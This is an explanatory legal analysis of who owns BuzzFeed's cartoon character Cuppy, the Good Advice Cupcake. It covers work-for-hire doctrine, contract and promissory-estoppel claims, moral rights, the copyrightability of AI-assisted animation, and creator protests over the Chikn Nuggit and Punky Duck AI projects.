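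The test for who counts as an employee comes from the Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A Washington charity for homeless people had hired the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a modern Nativity scene with a homeless family. The charity came up with the scene and gave Reid a good deal of direction. Neither side mentioned copyright until they disagreed over plans to take the sculpture on tour, and then both registered the copyright. The charity argued that the sculpture was a work made for hire because it had the right to control the result. The Court rejected that test and told judges to look at the whole working relationship, including who supplied the tools, where the work took place, how long it lasted, and whether the hirer provided benefits and paid payroll taxes. Reid had worked for less than two months in his own studio with his own tools, so he was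 an independent contractor.

Brantz worked full time at BuzzFeed for about nine years, and neither side disputes that she was an employee. It is harder to determine whether drawing Cuppy was part of her job.

Courts use a three-part test, borrowed from the general law on employers' responsibility for their staff, to decide whether an employee made a work as part of her job. The employer must prove that the work was of the kind she was hired to do, that she did it substantially within the time and place the job allowed, and that she was trying, at least in part, to serve the employer.

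*Avtec Systems, Incorporated v. Jeffrey G. Peiffer* (1994), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how the test works when an employee creates something at home that would also be useful at work. Peiffer, a full-time Avtec employee, had written a program to simulate satellite orbits, and simulating orbits was also his job. Avtec used the program to impress clients, gave Peiffer a $5,000 bonus after it helped win a contract, and in 1991 labelled it a trademark and advertised it as unique to the company. Peiffer never told Avtec that he considered the program his own, and he was meanwhile selling it through another firm. Avtec sued in 1992.

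The trial judge ruled for Peiffer on copyright, but the appeals court sent the case back because the judge had focused on a later, commercial version of the program instead of the original. The appeals court agreed that the program was the kind of work Avtec employed Peiffer to do. It also warned that employees who create that kind of work rarely win just because they did it at home in their free time. A federal court in Indiana quoted the warning as recently as 2026, according to the citation tracker Syfert.

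Peiffer won again anyway, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the result in *Avtec Systems, Incorporated v. Jeffrey G. Peiffer* (1995). He had spent about 6,240 unpaid hours on the program, on his own computer and initiative, and it wasn't related to any particular task Avtec had given him. The bonus, the client demonstrations and 83 paid hours of improvements came later. The court held that ownership is fixed when someone first creates a work in tangible form, and that an employer can't acquire it simply by using the work afterwards.

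This is encouraging for Brantz, but the judges called the facts close and deferred to the trial judge's view of them. The 1995 opinion is also unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent. Peiffer wasn't on a salary, whereas Brantz presumably was, and it is harder to say when a salaried creative employee is off duty.

### Copyright in a character

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone may draw a cupcake that gives rude advice. But a sufficiently distinctive character is protected apart from any one comic. An artist who put Cuppy in a new story would therefore still be copying her, even without tracing a panel.

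The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out the test for copyright protection of a character in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The Cuppy of the BuzzFeed comics should meet this test easily, because her face is consistent and the joke is always that something so sweet swears so much.

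A few early sketches might not be enough for copyright to protect the cupcake as a character. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect the Moodsters, five characters who each represented an emotion, partly because their appearance had changed greatly between versions. If the cupcake in Brantz's book pitch looked and behaved very differently from Cuppy, she may not have legally created the character until she drew the comic. She would still own the copyright in the sketches, but it would be of little use against a series that didn't resemble them.

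A character's owner has the right to make or license derivative works, so if BuzzFeed owns Cuppy, copyright doesn't require it to ask Brantz about a series. But the copyright in a derivative work covers only what that work adds, so one person can own an early version of a character while a company owns the traits added later.

### If Brantz first drew Cuppy for BuzzFeed

In this case BuzzFeed owns everything. BuzzFeed paid Brantz to draw comics, and a comic she drew for its website in working hours would meet all three parts of the test. It wouldn't matter that the idea was hers or that she had given Cuppy her own personality. Finishing the drawing at home wouldn't help her much either, if she was drawing it for BuzzFeed.

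She could also never get the copyright back. Authors who transfer a copyright can generally cancel the transfer after 35 years, but that right doesn't cover works made for hire.

The published accounts don't quite establish that this happened. Ferguson leaves open what the first drawing was for, and Synnistry adds that Brantz was sharing her own original work on social media while she worked at BuzzFeed. If she drew the first Cuppy comic for her own followers and it appeared on her personal account, BuzzFeed would have a harder time showing that she meant to serve the company. If she drew it for a BuzzFeed post, BuzzFeed owns at least that comic. The original post would probably show which is true.

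### If she first drew Cuppy for a children's book

Brantz would then have a real claim to the character in the pitch. If she made the pitch before she joined BuzzFeed in 2014, the company had no claim to it as an employer. If she made it later, a court would apply the three-part test. Illustration was the kind of work she did at BuzzFeed, though a children's picture book is somewhat different from a BuzzFeed post. The other two parts favour her. By her own account, she worked on her books at home after her BuzzFeed workday. She also made the pitch to a Disney imprint to get herself a book deal, which had no obvious benefit for BuzzFeed.

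BuzzFeed's success with Cuppy wouldn't undo that. Avtec had also promoted Peiffer's program as its own, and it lost.

But BuzzFeed would still own whatever its staff, including Brantz, added to the character in the later comics, the videos and the Facebook show, because they made those as part of their jobs. Brantz is unlikely to have pitched Disney a children's book full of swearing, so BuzzFeed might own Cuppy's habit of swearing while Brantz owned the original cupcake character. If the finished series, like Amazon's summary of it, contains no swearing or life advice, it may depend more on the part of Cuppy that Brantz would own.

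BuzzFeed would then need her permission for that part. It could argue that she gave it years ago by helping to build the brand. Courts can infer a licence from conduct, but an implied licence is always nonexclusive, as the Fourth Circuit noted in 1994, because exclusive rights must be granted in a signed document. A company with a nonexclusive licence generally can't transfer it without the owner's consent, which would complicate a series made with and for Amazon.

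After Peiffer won, Avtec kept only a licence that he could revoke at any time. Brantz might not be able to revoke BuzzFeed's licence as freely, because courts are less willing to let an owner revoke a licence that the other side has paid for, and BuzzFeed had paid her to develop Cuppy. The two sides would probably argue about what the licence covered. Permission to post comics and sell plush toys while Brantz was creative director doesn't obviously include a television series made after she left.

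All of this depends on a pitch that nobody has published, and the account of it probably comes from Brantz alone. Dated sketches or an email from the Disney imprint would make that account much stronger.

### If her contract assigned her creations to BuzzFeed

Even if Brantz won the argument about the three-part test, she could still lose Cuppy if she had signed a contract transferring ownership to BuzzFeed. Many employers have new staff sign contracts that assign to the company whatever they create while they work there, sometimes including what they make at home. A court would have to read the exact wording of any such clause to decide whether it covered Cuppy.

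The best-known example is *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment*, a dispute over Bratz dolls. Carter Bryant designed clothes and hairstyles for collectible Barbies at Mattel. In 2000, while he still worked there, he took drawings and a rough model of a new line of dolls to MGA, a competitor. Bryant's contract assigned to Mattel all "inventions" he conceived "at any time during my employment". It defined inventions to include designs but didn't mention ideas. Mattel won at trial, and the judge gave it control of most of the Bratz line.

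The Ninth Circuit overturned that result in 2010, holding that the trial judge had been wrong to treat the contract as clear. It was unclear whether "inventions" included an idea for a line of dolls or the name "Bratz", and whether "at any time during my employment" included Bryant's nights and weekends or only his working hours. A jury had to decide what the parties had meant. At the second trial, in 2011, the jury rejected Mattel's claim to own Bratz.

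Brantz's position would be much like Bryant's. Both were artists who worked on something close to their day jobs, possibly in their own time, with an outside company in mind. If her contract had Mattel's wording, she could make the same argument. If it instead assigned every "work of authorship", "whether or not during working hours", she would very likely lose. She also couldn't count on doing as well as Bryant. Graves (2019), in a law journal article on what employees create before they leave a job, argues that these contracts favour employers and that the case law is one-sided.

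State law might help Brantz a little. California does not enforce clauses that claim inventions an employee made entirely in her own time and without the employer's equipment, but it makes an exception for inventions related to the employer's business, and cartoons were part of BuzzFeed's. New York had no comparable statute until 2023, years after Cuppy appeared. These laws were also written for inventions and may not apply to a cartoon character at all.

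Under a valid assignment, BuzzFeed would own Cuppy today and could license her as freely as if she were a work made for hire. But Brantz would remain the legal author and could cancel the transfer after 35 years. That would be around 2050, too late to stop the Amazon series.

Brantz's employment contract is not public, and neither side has quoted from it. The only hint about its terms is that BuzzFeed doesn't appear to have claimed *Feminist Baby*, which she published with a Disney imprint in 2017 while BuzzFeed employed her. Her contract may have made an exception for children's books, or it may have had a broad ownership clause that BuzzFeed didn't bother to enforce against a book it had no use for. An exception would help her considerably if Cuppy really began as a book.

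Commentators who call BuzzFeed's ownership settled therefore assume either that Brantz first drew a recognisable Cuppy as part of her job, or that she signed a contract broad enough to cover what she drew elsewhere. Each is quite likely, but Synnistry relies only on her full-time employment, which doesn't establish either.

### The time limit

Even if Brantz owned Cuppy at the start, she may have waited too long to claim ownership in court. Copyright claims must be filed within three years. Each new infringement normally starts its own three-year period, so an owner can sue over this year's copies even if the copying began a decade ago. But a claim about who owns the copyright arises only once, so new copies don't extend the deadline.

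*Kwan v. Schlein*, a 2011 decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, shows how severe this can be. Shirley Kwan had worked on a book by Alan Schlein and asked for a credit on the title page, saying she had "ghostwritten this book", according to the legal blog Property, intangible. Schlein objected that she was a contract editor. The book came out in 1999 and named her only as editor. Kwan sued in January 2005, five months after the fourth edition appeared. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Kwan v. Schlein* (2011), she argued that she was suing over infringement, but the court held that the real dispute was about ownership. She had known since 1999 that Schlein denied her authorship. If an ownership claim is too late, an infringement claim that depends on it is barred too, according to FindLaw's note on the decision, *Kwan v. Schlein* (2011).

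The Second Circuit has kept to this rule. In *Simmons v. Stanberry* (2016), it threw out a claim over a beat used in a hit song because the song came out in the summer of 2007 and the plaintiff sued in December 2010, a few months too late. In *Charles v. Seinfeld* (2020), it said the time limit starts when a reasonably diligent plaintiff would have discovered that somebody disputed the ownership.

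These precedents could well help BuzzFeed, because it is based in New York. Open use of a work can start the three-year period. Loeb & Loeb's *Brand v. RMM* (2011) summarises a decision that this can happen when a defendant publishes the work with a copyright notice naming itself as owner, or exploits the work for years without paying the plaintiff royalties. BuzzFeed had been selling Cuppy merchandise and publishing under its own brand since 2018. Outsiders also described Cuppy as BuzzFeed's. SVA's *The Good Advice Cupcake* (2019), a post by Brantz's old art school, calls the project "Buzzfeed's Good Advice Cupcake" in the same sentence that names Brantz as one of the people running it. If the launch of the brand in early 2018 started the three years, they ran out in early 2021, when Brantz still worked at BuzzFeed and had no dispute with anyone about Amazon.

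She has a decent answer, because BuzzFeed gave her a salary, a promotion and a credit as creator. Kwan's co-author, by contrast, had refused Kwan a credit, and Simmons knew that the other side had repudiated its deal with him. The Webby Awards entry, for example, names BuzzFeed with the show and credits Brantz with creating it, which a company using the character under licence could also have written. While she was running the brand herself, she couldn't tell from BuzzFeed's use of Cuppy that it rejected any claim of hers. Courts in California are also stricter about what starts the limitation period, and require a plain and express denial of the other person's ownership.

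The assurances Brantz says she received could help either side. A promise to do nothing with Cuppy without her input would have given her less reason to suspect a dispute. But if she asked for legal protection and BuzzFeed told her she didn't need any, a judge might conclude that she already knew the company thought it controlled Cuppy.

BuzzFeed certainly denied Brantz's ownership in late May 2026, when it described Cuppy in its public reply as intellectual property "that it owns". If nothing earlier counts as a denial, she has until about May 2029 to sue, but it is safer to assume that she has less time, or none.

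### Registrations and copyright notices

Copyright exists without registration, but a registration made within five years of publication counts as initial evidence of who owns the work. The form asks for the author's name and whether the work was made for hire. If BuzzFeed registered the early comics in 2018, it would start with an advantage, though Brantz could still prove the certificate wrong. In Avtec v. Peiffer, both parties registered the same program within two weeks of each other, and the court ordered Avtec to withdraw its registration. Neither BuzzFeed nor Brantz has publicly cited a registration for Cuppy.

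The copyright notice in *Grab Life by the Balls* could be more revealing. Brantz co-wrote the book, so she would have seen the notice. If it names BuzzFeed, the company can argue that her three years started by October 2019 and ended by October 2022. If it names Brantz and Kupetsky, BuzzFeed would have to explain why it let two employees claim copyright in a book about its own character. Coverage of the dispute doesn't seem to have mentioned the notice, though anyone with the book could look it up.

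The trademark evidence is thin. Gleanmark's *BUZZFEED, INC*, a partial list of the company's filings, shows that BuzzFeed applied to trademark the names of several shows and brands in 2018 and 2019, when Cuppy was at her most popular, including *BuzzFeed Unsolved*, *Mom in Progress* and *Tasty Junior*, but not *The Good Advice Cupcake*. BuzzFeed may still have applied for it, because it also files through other companies. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/031* (2026) lists an application from one of them, Buzzfeed Media Enterprises, for Kupetsky's *Chikn Nuggit*. The application covers television, games and plush toys, and claims priority from a US application of 13 February 2026, just under three weeks before Kupetsky announced that she was quitting the show.

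A trademark for Cuppy wouldn't show who owns the character. Trademarks protect names and logos that identify a seller, and in the US a business can acquire rights in a name just by trading under it. BuzzFeed traded as *The Good Advice Cupcake* for years, so it probably has rights in that name even if it never registered it. If Brantz won the copyright in Cuppy, she might still have to give the character a different name on merchandise.

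## Whether anything limits what BuzzFeed may do with Cuppy

If BuzzFeed owns Cuppy, copyright law lets it make the Amazon series without asking Brantz. She would need another legal ground to challenge the series in court, and her best is the promise she says BuzzFeed made. US law gives her almost no moral rights here, and the laws that protect a person's identity don't cover a cartoon character that shares her temperament. The use of AI may leave parts of the series free for others to copy, but that wouldn't stop BuzzFeed from making it.

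### The assurances as a contract

A spoken promise can bind a company. To prove an oral contract, Brantz would have to show that BuzzFeed made an offer she accepted, that both sides meant it to be binding, that each gave the other something in exchange, and that the terms were definite enough for a court to identify a breach. If there was no exchange, she could try promissory estoppel, a rule that can enforce a promise without a contract. In New York, promissory estoppel requires a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and harm from that reliance.

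New York law probably applies because BuzzFeed has its headquarters there, but nobody has confirmed this. Law360 (2025) lists an employee's civil rights suit against the company in a New York federal court. That is only slight support, since a court in one state can apply another state's law. Brantz's contract may specify which state's law governs. California is the main alternative because BuzzFeed also has studios in Los Angeles.

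Assurances from BuzzFeed's staff would bind the company only if they had authority to give them, or if BuzzFeed gave Brantz good reason to think they did. IBTimes UK attributes the assurances to executives, which helps her case. A manager in the Animation Lab could presumably promise to show her next month's comics, but a promise about television deals years after her departure would be more convincing from someone senior. Brantz hasn't said who gave the assurances.

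In the promise Brantz describes, "never do anything with Cuppy" is fairly clear, but "without my input" could mean that BuzzFeed had to consult her or that it needed her approval. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), New York's highest court refused to enforce a clause renewing a shop's lease at a rent "to be agreed upon", because the lease gave no way to work out the rent. A judge might also find "input" too vague to enforce, or might enforce its minimum meaning and require BuzzFeed to have asked her before making a deal, which Brantz says it didn't do.

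What Brantz gave in exchange is less clear. In *Weiner v. McGraw-Hill* (1982), a publishing employee left his job for a competitor after a recruiter assured him that the new firm dismissed people only for just cause. The firm's handbook included the same assurance. He gave up benefits to move and later turned down other offers. After the firm fired him eight years later, New York's highest court let him sue for breach of contract. Brantz would need similar facts, such as having refused another studio's offer because of what BuzzFeed had told her. A promise made out of gratitude for work she had already done generally wouldn't be enforceable.

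If Brantz claimed promissory estoppel, she would most likely argue that she stopped asking for legal protection because BuzzFeed told her she would never need it. In 2018 or 2019, when Cuppy was gaining followers by the million and Brantz could have quit, she might well have got a clause requiring BuzzFeed to consult her. Losing that chance could be a real harm, but a court would struggle to calculate damages for it. BuzzFeed would also answer that if she discussed legal protection and got nothing in writing, she should have known not to rely on a spoken promise. Federal judges in New York have often said that the state doesn't recognise promissory estoppel in employment disputes, though Brantz could argue that her case is different because most of those cases were about jobs and pay. California courts are more receptive to employees who make this claim.

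New York's rule on written contracts may be Brantz's biggest obstacle. Section 5-701 of the state's General Obligations Law requires a signed document for an agreement that the parties can't perform within a year, or whose performance won't be complete "before the end of a lifetime". Judges read the one-year part narrowly, and in some states Brantz could argue that a duty to consult her would end with her death, which might come within the year. The words about a lifetime seem to rule out that argument in New York. She remembers BuzzFeed saying "never", which hurts her here because it implies a promise with no end. An email from an executive might satisfy the rule if it set out the terms and included the executive's name. Without one, she would probably have to show that refusing to enforce the promise would cause her an "unconscionable" injury, which courts rarely find.

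The Copyright Act separately requires a signed document to transfer copyright (Millett, 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*), so a claim that BuzzFeed orally gave Brantz a share of Cuppy's copyright would fail. A promise to consult her shouldn't have to meet that requirement, because it transfers no copyright.

Contracts that Brantz did sign could make a spoken promise even harder to enforce. Employment and severance agreements often contain a merger clause, which makes the document the whole agreement and so cancels earlier spoken promises on the same subject. Many also forbid unwritten changes, and New York generally enforces that too, so a promise made after she signed might be no easier to enforce than one made before. How she left could therefore matter. If BuzzFeed laid her off in January 2024, as Clownfish TV reports, it may have offered severance pay in return for a release of claims and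 a new merger clause. If she resigned in 2023, she may have signed nothing when she left.

Brantz would have until about 2032 to sue for breach of contract under New York's limit, which is six years from the breach. California allows only two years for an oral contract.

Even if Brantz won, she might not stop the series. Courts usually award money for a broken promise, and she might receive very little for being left out of a conversation about a series BuzzFeed could make anyway. A promised veto would be worth far more, since BuzzFeed would have had to buy her consent, but she would need better evidence that "input" meant a veto. She could allege fraud if she thought BuzzFeed never intended to keep its word, though its lawyers would quote her own phrase "in good faith" against her. Her claim looks weak under New York law based on what she has said publicly, but a dated email could improve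 it a good deal.

### Moral rights

Many countries give authors moral rights, which usually include the right to be credited and to object to distortion of a work. Authors keep these rights after selling the copyright. The closest US equivalent is the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs that exist in a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of up to 200. It excludes films and other audiovisual works, books, electronic publications, merchandise and works made for hire. Cuppy has appeared in nearly every excluded form. If Brantz drew an early sketch for a children's book in her own time, the Act might protect that sketch from damage, but it wouldn't prevent BuzzFeed from making new cartoons.

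Brantz probably can't demand a credit either, although Amazon's announcement credits BuzzFeed Studios as the creator. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had re-edited a television series about the Second World War after its copyright expired and sold it as its own production. The Supreme Court held that the federal law against misleading buyers about the origin of goods didn't require the company to credit whoever made the original series.

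The comedy group Monty Python had more success in 1976, after the American network ABC cut 24 of the 90 minutes of its programmes. The Second Circuit found that broadcasting the mutilated version as Monty Python's work could mislead the public. But the group had also kept the copyright in its scripts. Brantz could make a similar argument if Amazon advertised the series as hers, which it has not done so far.

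French law protects authors much more strongly. It gives them a perpetual right, which they can't sell, to respect for their name and their work, and an employment contract doesn't by itself take away an employee's rights as an author. John Huston directed *The Asphalt Jungle* in black and white, and the film's American owner later produced a colour version. When a French channel planned to broadcast that version, Huston's heirs and his co-writer Ben Maddow sued. In 1991 France's highest civil court held that both men were authors under French moral rights law, regardless of US law, under which Huston wasn't the film's author.

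If Prime Video streams the Amazon series in France, Brantz could in theory try the same thing there. BuzzFeed might reply that Cuppy is a "collective work", a French category for works that a company initiates and publishes under its own name. Brantz would also have to show that the series distorts the character. In 2007 the same French court overturned a ruling against two sequels to *Les Misérables*, because Hugo's moral rights didn't let his heir block sequels just for being sequels. Brantz would probably have a better case if Cuppy no longer swears or gives advice than if the only change is AI animation.

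### A character with her personality

US states also restrict the commercial use of a person's identity without permission. New York's statute covers a person's name, portrait, picture and voice. Cuppy doesn't share Brantz's name or appearance, and the Webby Awards entry for the Facebook show lists Kupetsky and Claudia Restrepo as the voice talent. If BuzzFeed cloned one of the show's voices for the new series, the woman who provided it might have a claim, but Brantz wouldn't.

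In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan complained that the makers of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* had modelled a character on her. New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure can count as a portrait, but rejected her claim because the character was a generic young woman whom people wouldn't recognise as Lohan. A similar claim by Brantz would face the further difficulty that Cuppy is a cupcake, not a human figure.

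California law goes further. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sued over robots that a company had installed in airport bars. Paramount owned the characters and had licensed them for the bars, so its position was much like BuzzFeed's. The Ninth Circuit still let the suit proceed, because owning a character doesn't give a studio the rights to an actor's own likeness. That principle would help Brantz if Cuppy had her face, since the actors' case depended on whether the robots looked like them.

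A temperament is much harder to own, because many people share it. If Brantz owned bluntly cheerful encouragement, she could also stop other cartoonists from writing characters who offer it.

The influencer Sydney Nicole Gifford tried to protect something almost as vague, her "aesthetic", when she sued a rival, Alyssa Sheil, in Texas for copying it. The case became known as the sad beige lawsuit. A judge allowed her claim for misappropriation of likeness to go ahead, according to the ABA Journal's *Influencer who sued rival for alleged copycat styling and 'aesthetic' has dropped*. But Gifford dropped the case in May 2025, as the law firm Clark Hill's *Surprise, Surprise* (2025) records, so no court decided whether an aesthetic counts as likeness. Unlike Cuppy, both women were also real people presenting themselves online.

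New legislation on AI copies of people might not help Brantz either. According to East Carolina University's *Copyright & AI*, the US Copyright Office found existing law inadequate and recommended a new federal law. The Office was concerned about software that realistically imitates a person's voice or appearance, and Cuppy has neither Brantz's voice nor her appearance.

### Copyright in AI-made material

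After the announcement, many fans argued that BuzzFeed couldn't own the series because nobody can copyright what AI generates. Synnistry correctly answers that BuzzFeed's right to make the series comes from owning Cuppy and doesn't depend on copyright in the new episodes. But it wrongly describes any media created with AI as "fair use or part of the public domain". Fair use is a defence for copying a work that copyright protects, while public domain material has no copyright. Copyright can protect parts of a series that people make partly with AI.

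The main official guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It concludes that people keep the copyright in what they create, even when they combine it with AI-generated material, and that no new law is needed. Prompts alone don't make someone an author, because they currently give the user too little control over how the software turns an idea into an image.

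To show that prompts don't give users enough control over the output, the U.S. Copyright Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image included the cat but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt, and it added a human hand holding the paper. The Office thinks rewriting the prompt many times doesn't help, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again. It left open the possibility that better tools could one day give users enough control.

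Copyright can, however, protect the parts of a person's own drawing that remain visible after software reworks it. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had software turn it into a photorealistic portrait. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, but not the lighting or three-dimensional features that the software had added. It refused to register an image that software had made by redoing another applicant's photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the original photograph no longer showed clearly enough. People can also gain protection by arranging generated images creatively or by changing them enough. A film with generated backgrounds or special effects is still copyrightable as a whole, even if they aren't protected separately.

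The leading court decision, from March 2025, is narrower. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, couldn't register the copyright in a picture with his software, the Creativity Machine, as its only author, because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to rule on it.

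The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The Court can still consider human authorship in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an article on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, predicts that the practical effect of the human authorship requirement will be "thin". That is surely right for BuzzFeed, since no studio with human writers and animators would name software as the only author of its work.

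*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal court in Colorado, could matter more, because a win for the plaintiff, Jason Allen, could make it easier for BuzzFeed to claim copyright in generated shots. Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image he had made using the AI image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the generated parts from his copyright application and rejected it when he refused, as The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* explains. Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard to his extensive work with the software. The case was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on 7 July, and no ruling seems to have followed.

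For example, a writer might script a shot for the sleepover in which Cuppy leaps off a bunk bed and shouts at her friends to go to sleep. An animator might then give the software an old drawing of Cuppy and a written description, and accept the fifth result without changing it.

| Part of the shot | Where it came from | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Cuppy's design | Earlier human drawings | Keeps its existing copyright |
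| The dialogue and the scene as written | The writer | Yes |
| Cuppy's exact movements, the bunk bed and the lighting | The software | Probably none |
| The order and timing of this shot among others | The director and editor | Yes, if creative enough |

If the animator had redrawn Cuppy's poses, copyright could have protected those changes too. Even without them, someone who reposted the shot would be copying Cuppy and the dialogue, and BuzzFeed could demand that they take it down. Someone who used only the bunk bed as a background would probably be safe. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* applies the same reasoning to AI images that show a human sketch, where other people still need a licence to use the sketch.

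Synnistry's prediction that BuzzFeed will struggle to block reuploads is therefore probably wrong, at least for clips with Cuppy in them. The series also would not put Cuppy herself in the public domain. Copyright in a new version "has no effect one way or the other" on the status of the older material, according to a congressional report quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office.

Cuppy's friends could be a bigger problem for BuzzFeed. If it used only written prompts to design a new friend, it might have no copyright in the character's design, and a competitor could sell a very similar toy. Trademark law might help, but only if buyers already associated the design with BuzzFeed. BuzzFeed therefore has a good commercial reason to pay an artist to draw Cuppy's friends.

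### What the law leaves to fairness

BuzzFeed could probably go ahead legally over Brantz's objections, but that doesn't settle whether it treated her fairly. One reason to give her a say is that she and BuzzFeed probably never bargained over Cuppy, since neither could have priced a character who would attract millions of followers when BuzzFeed hired her in 2014. By her account, Brantz also gave Cuppy much of her own personality, and she would know better than most people when a script got the character wrong. BuzzFeed could easily have asked her early on.

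How studios treat creators also affects the ideas creators bring to work. Millett quotes a Supreme Court opinion that copyright isn't "a special reward" for authors but a way to encourage new work. That seems to favour BuzzFeed, which had already encouraged Brantz by paying her. But an illustrator who sees what happened to Cuppy may keep her best ideas to herself, so studios that want those ideas have a reason to treat creators better than the law requires.

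On the other side, BuzzFeed took the financial risk. It paid Brantz whether or not her comics succeeded, and it paid the writers, animators and producers who helped turn one of them into a brand. If salaried creators had a permanent veto over their characters, a company could own a character for decades without ever being sure it could use it. Buyers would pay less for these characters, and employers would have less reason to invest in them. Brantz accepted her salary and a promotion, and she knew that BuzzFeed was building a business around Cuppy.

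Creators and owners have compromised before. Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster sold Superman to a comics publisher for $130 in 1938 and later lost in court when they tried to regain the rights. In 1975 the publisher's parent company, Warner Communications, agreed to pay each of them $20,000 a year and restore their credit, but it kept control of the stories.

A similar deal would be a reasonable default for a character like Cuppy. The creator would get a credit, some money if the character becomes valuable again, and an early conversation, but no veto. Brantz would deserve more if BuzzFeed talked her out of seeking a written guarantee, because she would have trusted its word and given up her best chance to protect herself. BuzzFeed could also have asked Amazon to name her as Cuppy's creator whether or not she joined the series, though she may not want her name on it.

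## Public pressure and the state of the series

After public protests, BuzzFeed withdrew Chikn Nuggit from an AI project in March 2026 at the request of the character's creator, Kyra Kupetsky. In May, also after protests, Jorge R. Gutierrez abandoned *Punky Duck*, an AI series he had planned to make for Amazon. Protest can sometimes win creators what copyright law wouldn't give them. But Kupetsky was still making a popular show for BuzzFeed, and Gutierrez could walk away from his own project. Brantz had left BuzzFeed years earlier and had no work to withhold, and BuzzFeed refused to change course.

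### Chikn Nuggit

Kupetsky announced her departure on 5 March on the show's official X and Bluesky accounts. In the statement, which Comics Beat reproduced, she said that she would stop voicing Chikn, that everyone on BuzzFeed's animation team opposed the plan, and that none of them was involved in the AI project, which hadn't started yet. She assured fans that no existing episode contained AI and asked them not to send anyone hate. Both posts soon disappeared, as did a third in which she wrote that BuzzFeed "seems to be deleting my posts".

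It isn't clear what BuzzFeed wanted to do with the character. Comics Beat later described the plan as using the series to train AI, but Kupetsky wrote only that Chikn would be "fed into AI for a project". That could mean training a model on old episodes, or just giving it a few drawings to copy.

The next day she told fans that she and BuzzFeed were having an "open dialogue", according to The Daily Dot. Fans threatened to stop watching anything from BuzzFeed, and some made YouTube videos supporting her. About a week after the first announcement, she said that BuzzFeed had agreed to leave Chikn out and that she was staying. Clownfish TV dates this to 12 March, but it was almost certainly 11 March. Daniel I (2026), whose Change.org petition opposed the plan, reported the news on 11 March and linked to a post by Kupetsky whose ID number, which encodes the time of posting, gives the same date.

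One Reddit user concluded that "bullying works," and The Daily Dot put the phrase in its headline. Daniel I disagreed, refusing credit for his petition because he thought Kupetsky's private talks would have succeeded without it. She thanked both the fans and the studio's leadership. BuzzFeed didn't immediately answer The Daily Dot's questions, so its reasons are unknown.

The fans probably helped, mainly by showing BuzzFeed that they would leave if Kupetsky did. But she also had bargaining power. *Chikn Nuggit* had more than 9 million followers across TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to Bubbleblabber's *Chikn Nuggit Creator Kyra Kupetsky Resigns from BuzzFeed to Protest AI Training* (2026). The show's *Official Merch Store* advertises new episodes three days a week. On that schedule, BuzzFeed would have needed a new lead voice almost immediately. If the rest of the team felt as strongly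 as she said, others might have left too.

BuzzFeed could hardly afford that. On 12 March, the day after the reversal, it told investors there was "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business (Bloomberg Government, *BuzzFeed Explores Strategic Options to Stave Off Insolvency*, 2026). Its lack of money also gave it a reason to want the AI project, but it seems to have decided that doing the project without Chikn would be easier than making *Chikn Nuggit* without Kupetsky.

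BuzzFeed gave way over Chikn Nuggit even though it probably had every right to use the character, so ownership doesn't explain the outcome. The merchandise store describes Chikn Nuggit as a BuzzFeed trademark, and Kupetsky doesn't seem to have thought the character was hers, since she told fans there was "a chance I will be given Chikn" in the future.

She may not have won a lasting guarantee. In her post she said Chikn would not be used for "the AI supported project", which covers only that project, but she added on her personal account that the character would "remain AI free". It is unclear whether BuzzFeed put either assurance in writing, which matters given what Brantz says happened to her.

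Daniel I expected BuzzFeed to continue the project with other material and did not object, because he had only wanted to stop it from using an artist's work without her approval. It remains unproven that the project became the Amazon series. If it did, Kupetsky's protest saved her own character but left BuzzFeed free to use Cuppy, whose creator had already left the company and so could not threaten to quit.

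### Punky Duck

Gutierrez was on the other side of the argument at first. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* reports that he had pitched *Punky Duck*, about a punk duck and his best friend, Smiley Cat, as an experiment in keeping artists in control of new technology. He also wanted to get an original series approved quickly, which strongly appeals to animators because original ideas can spend years in development and never reach the screen.

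Many of his admirers saw the deal as a betrayal. Graphika's *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program* records that users accused him of "selling out" and that someone briefly vandalised his Wikipedia page to say the same. It didn't help that at the launch, according to Clownfish TV, he compared AI-assisted animation to "having sex and then they hand you the baby". Many animators could take this as a joke about skipping the work they do for a living.

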